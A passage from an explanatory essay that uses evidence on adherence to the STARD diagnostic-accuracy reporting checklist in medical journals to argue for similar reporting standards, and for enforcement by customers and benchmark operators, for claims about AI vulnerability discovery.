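| *European Radiology* studies with a flow diagram, 2015 and 2019 | 21.4% | 50.0% |
| *European Radiology* studies with a two-by-two table, 2015 and 2019 | 9.5% | 19.4% |

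Judging by the last row, a checklist alone may not get AI companies to publish their false alarms. Sixteen years after the first version of STARD, four in five studies in that journal still lacked the table from which readers can calculate every other rate.

The gains may not all be due to STARD, because journals changed in other ways too. In the heart-scan study, reporting quality was more closely associated with a journal's impact factor than with whether its instructions mentioned STARD. But after adjustment for impact factor, adherence was flat before 2003 and then rose about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is some evidence that the checklist helped.

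Many researchers probably never used the STARD guidelines. In *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*, a review of 74 studies of emergency ultrasound, only five studies cited STARD in their methods. The studies still reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 STARD items, since items such as a statement of the study's aims are standard in any medical paper.

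Complete reporting helps reviewers notice a risk of bias, but it doesn't guarantee a well-designed study. *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases* collected QUADAS ratings for 308 studies of tests for blood clots, and only 39% had a low risk of bias in every area.

AI vulnerability discovery also lacks medicine's main way of enforcing standards. Gringras and Salahshoor want journal editors, peer reviewers and funders to require their checklist, but many of the most important claims about AI and vulnerabilities appear on company websites, where no outside editor can require changes. Large customers could make the twelve items a condition of purchase, and open-source projects could ask scanning services what share of their past reports were accepted before agreeing to take part. The operators of public benchmarks have the most direct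 influence, because they can refuse to list a score until the developer also submits results on safe code.
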